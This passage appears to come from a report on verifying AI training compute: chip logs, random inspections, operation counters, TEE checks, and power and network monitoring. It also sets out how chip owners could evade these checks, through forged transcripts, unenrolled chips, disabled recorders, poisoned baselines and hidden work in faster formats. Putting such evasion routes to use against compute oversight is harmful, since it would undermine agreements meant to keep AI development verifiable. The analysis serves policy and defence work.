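An inspector would later choose chips at random and read their hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to produce the matching weights and a transcript of the training run that led to them, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips used 2,000 of them for a forbidden run that lasted 30 days. At Shavit's example rate of one snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips would have at least one. A randomly chosen chip would therefore hold evidence with a probability of 0.02 × 0.95, or 1.9%.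 The chance of catching the company with n inspections is

1 − (1 − 0.019)ⁿ

which reaches 90% at about 120 chips.

The number of inspections stays manageable for very large runs. Shavit estimated that detecting any run of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

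Nobody yet has a reliable way to verify the transcripts. An owner might build a false transcript that ends in the right weights, and researchers had already defeated an earlier scheme called proof of learning. In 2026, Ansari still rated transcript verification as needing research and development. It is also hard to distinguish AI training on the chip from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so Shavit's plan exempts some chips from logging.

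### Counting operations across a cluster

Two reports from 2025 developed the idea for the tamper-proof security processors that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues had proposed. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), each processor attaches a verifiable receipt to the data it passes on. The receipt records how much computation went into the data and could include hashes of the training material.

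In the second report, Petrie and Aarne explain why a complete log would be too large. They estimate that each accelerator would produce about 10 kilobytes of instruction records per second, or 86 terabytes a day for 100,000 accelerators. They propose instead that each processor keep a table with one running count of operations for every accelerator that has contributed to its data.

Keeping a separate count for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With a table of separate counts, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, and correctly reports 3,000. When tables differ, the processor keeps the highest count for each accelerator. A table for a million accelerators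 would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes accelerators routinely exchange.

An owner could try to reset the operation count by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as new data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose logging a hash of everything that enters the cluster, then requiring either an auditor's explanation or a long delay. If each run could use at most 10²⁶ operations and restarts took three months, they estimate that reaching 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months.

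To protect trade secrets, the owner could keep the full records private and release them only after an incident. The owner would have to preserve the records, because the signed hashes would expose a changed record but couldn't recover a deleted one.

### Prototypes in 2026

By September 2026, researchers had built software that records every update in a real training run, where each update slightly changes the model's weights. The program, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), adds an entry for each update to a signed hash chain, with fingerprints of the training data and of the model before and after. It also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and checks that the results match the record.

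For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. If an owner falsified 300 updates, checking 1% of updates would include at least one falsified update about 95% of the time. The overhead seems acceptable for occasional audits, but the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs, and the test doesn't show how the overhead would grow at that scale.

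The scheme's weak point is how it protects the signing program. Liu and Sharma run the program as obfuscated code on the trainer's own computer, and assume that the trainer can't copy or change it. A state could assign a team of engineers to try. A hardware root of trust would protect the program better, although a dishonest owner can attack that too.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) instead uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the processor. The TEE repeats randomly chosen training steps and stops the run if the GPU's results differ too much from its own. The GPU's operator doesn't know in advance which steps the TEE will check. This design works with older GPUs that have no confidential mode, but the TEE is much slower than the GPU, so it can check only a small share of the steps.

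Hashing large models also takes time. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) splits the data into fixed-size chunks, has the GPU hash them in parallel, and combines the results into one final hash on the CPU.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes that a TPM sign a record of each answer a model gives. The record would contain the time and hashes of the question, the answer and the model's weights. But the TPM can't verify which model produced the answer and relies on software to report the right hash, so a customer also has to check the machine's start-up measurements and trust the program they describe.

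### What the log never recorded

All these methods detect changes to a record after the chip has signed it. An owner who wants to hide a training run may find it easier to prevent the run from being logged accurately in the first place.

| What the owner does | What the log shows | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a signed record | A hash or signature that doesn't match | None needed, unless the signing key is stolen |
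| Gives the recorder false input | A valid record of something that didn't happen | Repeating samples of the work |
| Uses chips that nobody enrolled | Nothing | Chip inventories and inspections |
| Switches the recorder off | A gap, or an idle chip | Power and network measurements |

An inspector can test a training record by taking one saved version of the model, repeating the next few hundred updates and comparing the result with the next saved version. The two only have to match closely, because small hardware differences make even honest repetitions drift apart. A mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating, because faulty hardware can also cause one. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) cites studies in which about one processor core in a thousand gave wrong results without reporting an error.

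The inspector needs to do this on a computer that both sides trust, since the owner won't hand over valuable weights to a rival. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such shared facilities "a tall order". Repetition is also harder to trust when the training data doesn't exist in advance. Shavit suggests having the chip log a hash of the data before training starts, so that the owner can't invent data to fit the result. But Shavit doesn't see how to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data as it learns. That is a large gap, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

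**Chips outside the system.** A log can't reveal a chip that never wrote to it. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory, since fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make suitable chips in 2023, and recording every owner in a shared directory. Random inspections would check that the directory was still accurate. This approach can't account for the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold by 2023, many of which lack the necessary security features.

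An inventory lets inspectors add up the chip-hours. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors verify the logs for 96% of those hours, the remaining 288,000 equal 400 chips working full time. By Shavit's figures, which assume perfect efficiency, that would be enough to train GPT-3 (2020) three times, but less than half of what PaLM (2022) required. Whether a 4% gap is acceptable therefore depends on the size of training run that the agreement forbids.

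If an owner disables the recorder, as a customer could disable the agent behind NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, the log may look as if the chip were idle. A working chip draws much more power than an idle one, and an inspector can measure that without trusting the chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one H200. A program learned the current pattern of the declared work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests to a model, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

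Cheating got much easier when the baseline recording was corrupt. The program set its alarm threshold from about half an hour of supposedly permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to that recording raised the threshold so far that the program missed all of one hidden run, with no sign of a fault. Kimpson also didn't test an owner who adapts to the detector. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested evasion methods against a power meter outside the chips. The best method escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model, which would discourage a company more than a determined state.

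Power readings are a poor measure of the amount of hidden work because the energy per operation depends on the numbers being processed, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these effects on A100 GPUs. In the worst case, the readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. For example, if declared work fills half the time and hidden work runs twice as fast in the other half, the hidden work equals 100% of the machine's capacity in the declared format.

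A tested schedule hid at least 41%. The strictest extra conditions, which included repeating the declared work under observed settings, reduced the limit to 5.9%. In a data center with 10,000 chips, that is still the output of 590 chips.

Network measurements can catch the results of hidden work leaving the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every outside connection to hash all the traffic. The owner keeps the original data, and an auditor later asks for randomly chosen pieces to compare with the hashes. If the owner had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. Passive optical splitters let the owner confirm that the auditor receives only hashes, so neither side has to trust the other's processor.

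Nobody has built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The device wouldn't detect a hidden training run while the model stayed inside, and someone could carry the finished weights out on a disk. The design therefore also depends on guards and cameras to ensure that nothing leaves except through the monitored cables.
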